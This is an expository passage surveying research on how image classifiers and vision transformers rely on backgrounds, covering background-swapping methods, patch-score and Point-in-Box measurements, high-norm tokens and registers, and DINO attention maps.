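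All these networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so the bird features may have come from that earlier training. To address this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as an easy cue and a harder object in the bottom half. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only that digit and got every picture wrong where it didn't match the object. A new last layer could still recover the object with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck from CIFAR-10. When the top digit didn't match the object in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a new last layer recovered the object almost fully in all cases. This agrees with the proofs in which networks learn the shortcut first and such exceptions keep the object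 learnable.

In one experiment on ImageNet-9, researchers froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on unaltered pictures. The network scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on Mixed-Rand. Adding Mixed-Rand pictures to the fitting set improved both scores substantially and reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures only slightly. Much of the background dependence in these networks is therefore in the weights of the last layer.

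According to a later version of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, the follow-up study *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features learned by different training methods. On several problems with misleading cues, ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist such cues. Much of those methods' advantage may therefore come from a better last layer.

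The new last layer needs training examples that break the link between object and background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed all birds on mismatched backgrounds from the Waterbirds training data. After last-layer retraining, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 15.1%, compared with 90.7% when such birds were available. The network probably still had the bird features, as in the experiment on grey, but the background predicted the label equally well in the retraining data.

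### Training on swapped backgrounds

Researchers can make the missing examples by placing objects on random backgrounds. The third network in the first table trained only on such pictures. Its accuracy is nearly the same on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the background gap is almost gone. But it gets only 73% of unaltered pictures right, 13 points fewer than the network trained on ordinary pictures, because it doesn't use backgrounds that would have helped.

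Roder and Schweighofer automate background swapping with AutoBackSwap, which trains a small network to mark the patches of a picture that show the object. On Waterbirds, this took hand-labelled patches for only 287 pictures. A second network fills the hole that the object leaves in its background. During training, the method randomly shifts, rotates and resizes each object and places it on randomly chosen backgrounds.

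When the Waterbirds training set had no exceptions, accuracy on the worst combination was 92.2% with AutoBackSwap and 33.4% with ordinary training. The next-best method, which uses exact outlines of all the training birds, reached 79.1%. When the training set included exceptions, AutoBackSwap beat last-layer retraining by only a little more than 2 points. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, it raised worst-combination accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. It brought no gain on the easiest task with generated dog pictures (88.9% against 89.1%).

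The quality of the filled-in backgrounds hardly matters. Replacing the second network with a patch of average colour lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Marking too few patches as bird lowered accuracy far more, probably because parts of the bird then stayed in the backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer also tried a mixture of standard augmentations that included CutMix, and it lowered the worst-combination accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. This fits the concern that CutMix trains a network to use every predictive part of a picture, including grass, though the mixture doesn't isolate the effect of CutMix.

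These tests have between two and four classes. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) swapped backgrounds across all of ImageNet and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. With simple augmentation, the accuracy of a Base-size vision transformer rose from 69.5% to 75.5%. With strong augmentation, including CutMix, it stayed at 81.9%, although a larger transformer still gained 3 points. ForAug can mix unaltered pictures into the training set, and it also varies the position and size of the object. This may explain why, unlike Mixed-Rand training, it didn't lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also means that the gains don't come from the backgrounds alone.

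Aniraj and colleagues use one transformer to look at the whole picture and select the patches that belong to the object, and a second to classify using only those patches. The background gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for an ordinary DINOv2 of the same size, while ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (84.3% against 84.6%). With perfect outlines of the birds in Waterbirds, masking the input gave 97.2% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 84.0% for masking the final tokens, which have already taken in content from the background.

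### When the background is good evidence

Xiao and colleagues don't treat all use of the background as an error. They point out that people use context too, and that it may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. The background usually helps in ordinary photographs. It fooled the network trained on ordinary pictures on only 3% of the test pictures, while 35% seemed to need it to be classified correctly. They infer that networks rely on the background more than people do, because people can recognise most ImageNet objects without it, but they didn't test people on the altered pictures.

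Odds can show how a classifier should combine evidence from an object and its background. Suppose a distant brown shape is twice as likely to be a cow as a bear, judging by its outline alone, and a pasture is 19 times as likely behind a cow as behind a bear. If the two clues are independent for each animal, the odds for a cow are 38 to 1, and the classifier is right to use the pasture. Now suppose the animal is close, and its face alone makes a bear 10,000 times as likely as a cow. The same pasture reduces the odds for a bear to about 526 to 1, so the classifier should still answer "bear".

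A background gap of zero is not the right target for pictures with unclear objects. But a network that classifies a clearly visible bear as a cow because the bear is standing in a pasture relies too much on the background, as Hermann and colleagues' networks did on Waterbirds.

The odds of 19 to 1 also apply only to pictures that resemble the classifier's training set. In a valley where bears often graze in pastures, the correct ratio might be close to 1, and a classifier that learned its ratio elsewhere would be overconfident about every unclear animal. How much a classifier should use the background therefore depends on where people will use it, which can't be determined from the training photographs or a swapping test.

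## Patch responses tracked during the training of full-size networks

Shi and colleagues measured a full-size network's responses to object and background patches throughout training on ImageNet. In their vision transformer, the patch most similar to the network's representation of the whole picture lay outside the object in more than half of the pictures, both early and late in training. They concluded that transformers use the background as a shortcut, but their masking test suggests another explanation, that the prediction depends on the object's pixels and that information from those pixels has moved into background tokens.

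### Patch score and Point-in-Box

The patch score compares one patch with the whole picture. If $x_p$ is the final vector of patch $p$ and $g$ is the network's final representation of the picture, the score is their cosine similarity,

$$S_p = \frac{\langle x_p, g\rangle}{\|x_p\|\,\|g\|}.$$

In a transformer, $g$ is the final CLS token. A ResNet has no such token, so Shi and colleagues use the average of its final patch responses. Because the formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, a token's length does not affect its score.

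Point-in-Box is the share of pictures in which the highest-scoring of the 196 patches lies inside a box that annotators drew around an object. It uses only ImageNet test pictures with a single box. If the boxes cover 40% of the picture on average, picking patches at random would give a score of 40%.

### A flat curve during training

Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 (the Base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches) and a ResNet-50 with the same settings. The transformer's accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42% to 44%. The ResNet's score was higher throughout. The researchers found a similar difference between finished networks trained in other ways.

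| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Without labels (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | |
| On images paired with captions (CLIP type) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

They infer from the flat curve that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. The curve is weak evidence for this, because the highest-scoring patch in an untrained network can be almost anywhere. A score that starts near 42% and stays there could also mean that that patch's position never comes to depend much on the object. The curve does show that a transformer can become much better at classifying without its final patch tokens lining up with the object.

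Two features of the comparison favour the ResNet. Its global representation is the average of its patch responses, so a patch with a strong response pulls the average toward itself, whereas a CLS token has no such link to any patch. A ResNet-50 also ends with a 7×7 grid, compared with 14×14 for the transformer, and a coarser grid makes it easier to hit the box.

### Which pixels the prediction needs

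In a masking test, Shi and colleagues ranked the patches of each picture by patch score, blanked some of them in the input picture, and ran the trained ViT-B/16 again. Blanking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Blanking the lowest-scoring 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

Most high-scoring patches show background, while object patches mostly have low scores. The network still classifies well when the high-scoring patches are removed, but fails when the low-scoring ones are, so its predictions evidently depend mostly on the object's pixels. Yet when the background is present, its final tokens resemble the CLS token, which encodes the class. This is probably because attention lets a background token take in content from the object's tokens or the CLS token in every layer.

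Average accuracy could hide opposite changes across images, because the network needs the background to classify some images but misclassifies others because of it. The blanked region may also show the object's outline, which gives some information about the label. Neither effect is likely to explain the large difference between the two kinds of masking.

However, the test alters pixels, so it can't show how object information reaches the CLS token. The information may come directly from the object's tokens or pass through background tokens first. One could find out by leaving the image intact and blocking the CLS token's attention to background tokens in the late layers.

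Most theorems showing that attention concentrates on object patches concern a single layer. In that setting, a background token still represents its own patch when the network uses it, which is not the case in a 12-layer network.

### The lazy-aggregation hypothesis

Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. An image-level label doesn't indicate which patches matter, most patches in many photographs are background, and global attention lets any token take in content from any other. They argue that under these conditions, the easiest way to lower the loss is to spread the object's information over the many background tokens and collect it from there.

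A network that recognizes cows by the grass behind them fails when the cow stands on a beach. Storing information about the cow in grass tokens is a different kind of shortcut, because the network still uses evidence from the cow itself. Shi and colleagues write about both, but the masking test supports only the second.

They tested the two supposed causes separately. To reduce the share of background tokens, they trained a Base-size transformer with 28-pixel patches. To limit the spread of information, they trained a Small-size transformer in which some or all layers let a token exchange content only within a small window of neighbours.

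| Change | Point-in-Box before and after | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 28-pixel patches | 44% → 52% | 62% → 55% |
| Window attention in four layers | 50.1% → 52.1% | 72.3% → 71.7% |
| Window attention in all layers | 50.1% → 59.8% | 72.3% → 63.9% |

Part of the gain from larger patches may be due to geometry. Larger patches reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. If that proportion fell from 60% to between 50% and 54%, a randomly chosen patch would land in the box 6 to 10 percentage points more often, which is close to the observed gain of 8 points.

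The window experiment is better evidence that attention carries object information into the background, because the grid stays the same. Restricting attention to windows in every layer raised Point-in-Box by almost 10 points but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The lower accuracy makes the result harder to interpret, since a weaker network may differ in other ways. Even with windows in every layer, the transformer didn't reach the ResNet's Point-in-Box of 68.4%, so long-range attention is probably not the whole explanation.

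### Other transformers point the other way

In a transformer that classifies from the CLS token, the loss doesn't depend on the patch tokens that come out of the last layer, so training doesn't directly make them more or less similar to the CLS token. For these networks, Schaffer and colleagues therefore scored the tokens one layer earlier. The share of images in which object tokens scored higher on average than background tokens varied widely between networks.

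| Network | Pictures in which object tokens scored higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 98.7% |
| DeiT, a recipe for training transformers on less data, Base size | 92.2% |
| DeiT, Small size | 1.4% |
| CLIP-type networks trained with a contrastive loss | 1.5% to 13.8% |
| SigLIP, which scores each picture and caption pair separately | 22.5% |

The first two networks have the conditions thought to produce lazy aggregation (image-level labels, global attention and plenty of background), yet their object tokens nearly always score higher than their background tokens. The two DeiT networks share a training recipe but differ in size, and their results fall at opposite extremes. Schaffer and colleagues found that the reversal was unrelated to low accuracy or token length. Within DINOv2-Large, the pattern differed between pictures of animals and pictures of other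 things.

These results don't directly contradict the Point-in-Box scores, because Point-in-Box uses only the highest-scoring patch, while these results use averages. If a cow's tokens score 0.5 on average and the background tokens 0.3, a single sky token at 0.9 is enough for a miss. The two sets of results also come from different layers, which affects the comparison. But these results show that labels and global attention don't necessarily make the background score higher. Shi and colleagues' hypothesis may describe some training runs well without explaining how transformers learn in general.

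### Selective pooling

Shi and colleagues propose a remedy that they call LazyStrike, which replaces the CLS token with an average over selected patches. Each final patch token is a list of numbers, one per channel, and the method works as follows:

1. Smooth each token's list along the channels by removing its fast variations, which gives a smoothed value $\hat x_{ij}$ for patch $i$ and channel $j$.
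2. Compute a stability score, which is high where the smoothed value is positive and close to the original:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}.$$

3. In each channel, average the original values $x_{ij}$ of the $K$ patches with the highest stability scores.

The classification head then takes these averages as input. The small constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Shi and colleagues argue that object patches have a more uniform meaning than background patches, and so vary less from channel to channel. This argument is strange because the order of the channels in a transformer is arbitrary. Shuffling the channels along with the weights gives an equivalent network, so smoothness along the channels has no meaning until training with this pooling gives it one.

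The method raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for training with labels, from 39.8% to 50.1% for training with captions, and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. It also improved results on tasks that require locating objects. When a Large CLIP network labelled regions of VOC photographs without further training, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 17.1% to 72.4%.

Their tests of different values of $K$ help separate the effects. They measured ImageNet accuracy and object discovery in a label-trained transformer with 49 patches. Object discovery is the share of pictures in which a box derived from the network's patch responses matches a real object.

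| How the network forms its global representation | ImageNet accuracy | Object discovery on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 59.1% | 14.1% |
| Average over all patches | 64.3% | 15.3% |
| Selective pooling, 1 patch per channel | 64.6% | 30.4% |
| Selective pooling, 7 patches per channel | 64.8% | 32.1% |
| Selective pooling with all 49 patches | 64.9% | 15.8% |

Almost all the gain in accuracy comes from dropping the CLS token, since averaging over all patches does nearly as well as selective pooling. Selecting patches doubles object discovery with almost no loss of accuracy, so selective pooling avoids the trade-off between classifying and locating objects that window attention has. The table also shows that averaging over all patches, as a ResNet does, wasn't enough to make this transformer locate objects, which addresses one concern about the comparison with ResNets.

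In the caption-trained network, max pooling, a simpler method that takes the largest value in each channel, scored 71.9% on VOC regions, compared with 75.9% for the best version of selective pooling and 10.7% for the ordinary network. Most of selective pooling's improvement therefore comes from using few patches per channel rather than from the smoothing. Max pooling lowered ImageNet accuracy from 55.8% to 53.1%, while the best selective version raised it slightly, to 56.2%.

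These gains concern where class information sits in the network, and they don't establish that selective pooling would help a classifier recognise a cow on a beach.

### High-norm tokens in the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues) describes the outlier tokens that led to the use of registers, mainly in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most of its final tokens had a length (norm) below 100, but 2.37% had a length above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the rest. They occurred mostly on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as plain sky.

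To find out what these tokens hold, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens.

| What the linear model predicts | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token | From the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| The type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| The model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

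High-norm tokens have lost much of the information about their own patch and instead hold information about the whole image. The difference between these tokens and others is small for ImageNet classes and very large for aircraft and cars, where the label depends on fine details.

The timing also differs from Shi and colleagues' account, in which the bias is present from the start. High-norm tokens appeared only after a third of the training and became distinct around layer 15. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. Darcet and colleagues suggest that a large network, given enough training, learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

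Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these experiments on more networks in 2026 and confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2. In the other networks, size was a poor predictor of high-norm tokens. The Small version of DeiT III and the Base version of OpenCLIP, an open CLIP-type model, both had them. The Base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. DINO and the Base-size DINOv2 had none.

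The role of high-norm tokens also depends on the architecture. In Swin, a transformer with window attention, they formed clusters that matched meaningful regions and predicted the class slightly better than ordinary tokens (76.2% against 74.1%). In PVT, which shrinks the grid of tokens from stage to stage, they predicted the class worse than ordinary tokens (63.5% against 69.3%) but predicted their own position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the cause of high-norm tokens is still unknown.

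### How the information gets there

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long tokens to particular neurons. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, the tokens became long right after the small network that processes each token in layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons there consistently responded strongly at the positions of these tokens across images.

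They then edited these neurons while the network processed a picture. They set each neuron's response to its highest value at a patch they chose and to zero everywhere else, and the high-norm token appeared at that patch. They could also arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. When they moved the response to an extra blank token outside the picture, the patches had no outliers and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same (86.3% for DINOv2-Large). When they switched the neurons off, OpenCLIP's accuracy without further training fell by about 20%.

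This is the clearest evidence that the network uses these tokens to store information rather than for what their patches show, since a patch of sky works as well as a blank token. The finding can help defend CLIP models, which often misclassify an object when someone has written a misleading word on it. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the writing erased it from the computation and cut the success rate of these attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%.

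Neurons that lengthen a token don't explain how it comes to hold information about the whole picture. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, point to the attention that patch tokens give to the CLS token. They give a simplified argument for why this attention matters. Suppose that the CLS token keeps its direction and doubles in length at each layer, and that every patch token gives it an attention weight of at least $\epsilon$. Each patch token adds a weighted average of all tokens to itself. Its distance from the CLS token can then grow by a factor of at most $2-\epsilon$, while the length of the CLS token grows by a factor of 2. Relative to that length, the largest distance $\rho$ shrinks at every layer:

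$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)\rho_\ell .$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, at most 60% of the distance remains after ten layers, and with $\epsilon=0.4$, at most 11% remains. The argument leaves out most of a real transformer, and it applies equally to all patches, so it doesn't explain why only a few become outliers.

Ma and colleagues followed 100 photographs through DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, and identified the background patches that received more of the CLS token's final attention than any object patch. These patches first attended unusually strongly to the CLS token in layers 13 to 15. The length of their feature vectors rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to concentrate its attention on them in layers 18 to 20.

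To test whether the first step causes the later ones, Ma and colleagues capped the attention that any patch could give to the CLS token in each layer.

| Cap on attention to the CLS token | Average length of the singled-out patches | Average length of other background patches | CLS attention on the singled-out patches | CLS attention on object patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 | 0.415 |
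| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 | 0.410 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 | 0.450 |

With lower caps, the singled-out tokens were shorter and drew less attention, even though the cap didn't restrict the CLS token's own attention. This makes a causal link likely. Under a complete block, the tokens were still two and a half times as long as other background tokens, so the CLS token can't be the only source of their extra length. Background tokens can also take in content directly from the object's tokens.

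The same measurements may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the token that dominated a DINOv2-Large attention map had an ordinary length. They measured lengths after the model's last layer, in which lengths drop sharply. Ma and colleagues measured one layer earlier to avoid this drop.

The starting weights also matter. In *Procedural Core* (2026), setting them differently reduced the share of high-norm tokens from 2.20% to 1.39% and the peak share of attention these tokens received from 50.4% to 17.7%.

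### Seven billion weights

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained without labels. In test runs of 150,000 steps, high-norm tokens appeared again, mostly in the background. Adding four registers removed them but barely changed performance, with ImageNet accuracy going from 86.4% to 86.6% and a score for labelling every pixel of a scene from 53.2 to 53.0.

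The main training run, which had registers from the start, lasted much longer and developed a different problem. ImageNet accuracy kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the network became worse at segmentation (assigning a class to each part of a picture from its patch tokens), and by the end it was worse than it had been early in training. Over the same period, the cosine similarity between the CLS token and the patch tokens rose, while the lengths of the patch tokens stayed stable.

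This similarity is the patch score. It was tracked through a much larger training run than that of Shi and colleagues, and it changes late in training. The training objective may be part of the reason. DINOv3 learns partly by predicting the representations of hidden patches, which favors tokens that keep local information, and partly by matching representations of whole pictures. Siméoni and colleagues observe that the whole-picture objective dominates as training goes on.

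Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. Let $X_S$ be the matrix of patch tokens of the current network, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same for the earlier version. The extra loss is

$$\big\|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\big\|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of squared differences between the two tables of patch-to-patch similarities. It leaves the tokens free to change as long as patches that were similar stay similar. Siméoni and colleagues added it only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. References from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps did harm, presumably because its patch tokens had already deteriorated.

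Gram anchoring had little effect on most tests of whole-image recognition. The resemblance between patch tokens and the CLS token is therefore probably a side effect of long training and unnecessary for good classification.

### Why registers leave Point-in-Box unchanged

Registers gave the largest improvements in object discovery, where they raised a DINOv2-Large model's score on VOC 2007 from 35.3% to 55.4%. But registers slightly lowered Point-in-Box, by 1.2 points in the label-trained transformer and 2.2 points in the caption-trained one.

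Registers take over the role of the outlier tokens, about 2% of the total, and leave the others as they were. Darcet and colleagues checked this by comparing ordinary patch tokens in networks with and without registers. A linear model recovered the patch's position in 65.8% of cases with registers and 66.3% without, and the type of aircraft in 14.5% with and 15.5% without. The ordinary background tokens, which far outnumber the outliers, keep whatever resemblance to the CLS token they had, so the highest-scoring patch can still be a background patch once the outliers are gone.

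The patch score also doesn't depend on a token's length, so shortening a token changes its score only if its direction changes too. In DINOv3, patch tokens kept a stable length but still grew more similar to the CLS token. DINO has no high-norm tokens, but its Point-in-Box score is still only about 45%.

Object discovery improves because LOST, the method behind the scores above, starts from one patch and adds others that resemble it. A few outliers in the background can spoil this process. Registers don't always help object discovery, though. In OpenCLIP, the score on VOC 2007 fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with registers, apparently because the vectors that LOST used for this model were already free of outliers.

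### Object-shaped attention without labels

The low Point-in-Box score of DINO is surprising, because DINO is famous for attention maps that look like outlines of objects. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of a picture, and the student receives those plus several small ones. A small crop that shows only a cow's leg has to produce the same output as a large crop of the same photograph. This probably favours whatever the crops have in common, which in many photographs is the main object.

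Caron and colleagues took the CLS token's attention in the last layer, kept the patches that together received 60% of it, and compared them with the true outlines of objects in VOC photographs. For the best attention head, they measured the overlap, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In a Small transformer with 16-pixel patches, the overlap was 45.9% with DINO, 27.3% with label training and 22.0% with random weights. Choosing the best head raises all three scores, but DINO's is still much higher than the other two.

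*Teaching Matters* (2022) reports that three other methods that train without labels, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, can produce attention maps that match objects about as well as DINO's. Networks trained with labels or captions had much worse maps in their late layers, but the maps from their early and middle layers were more comparable. This could happen if information about the object spreads to other tokens in the later layers, though attention maps alone can't confirm it.

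Attention maps and patch scores measure different things. An attention weight depends on how well the CLS token's query matches a patch's key at the start of the last layer, and Caron and colleagues could pick the best of six heads. The patch score compares the tokens that come out of that layer, after all the heads have contributed. Attention can therefore fall largely on the cow even when the final patch token closest to the CLS token belongs to the sky. With an overlap of 45.9%, the attention map itself may also include a good deal of background.

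*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) traces the stray background spots in DINO's attention maps to the CLS token, which summarises the whole image. Information about objects is easier to find in the similarities between patches, and is spread across the queries, keys and values of many layers. Grouping attention heads by these similarities and keeping the group that responded to objects improved object discovery by 3.6 to 12.4 points without further training.
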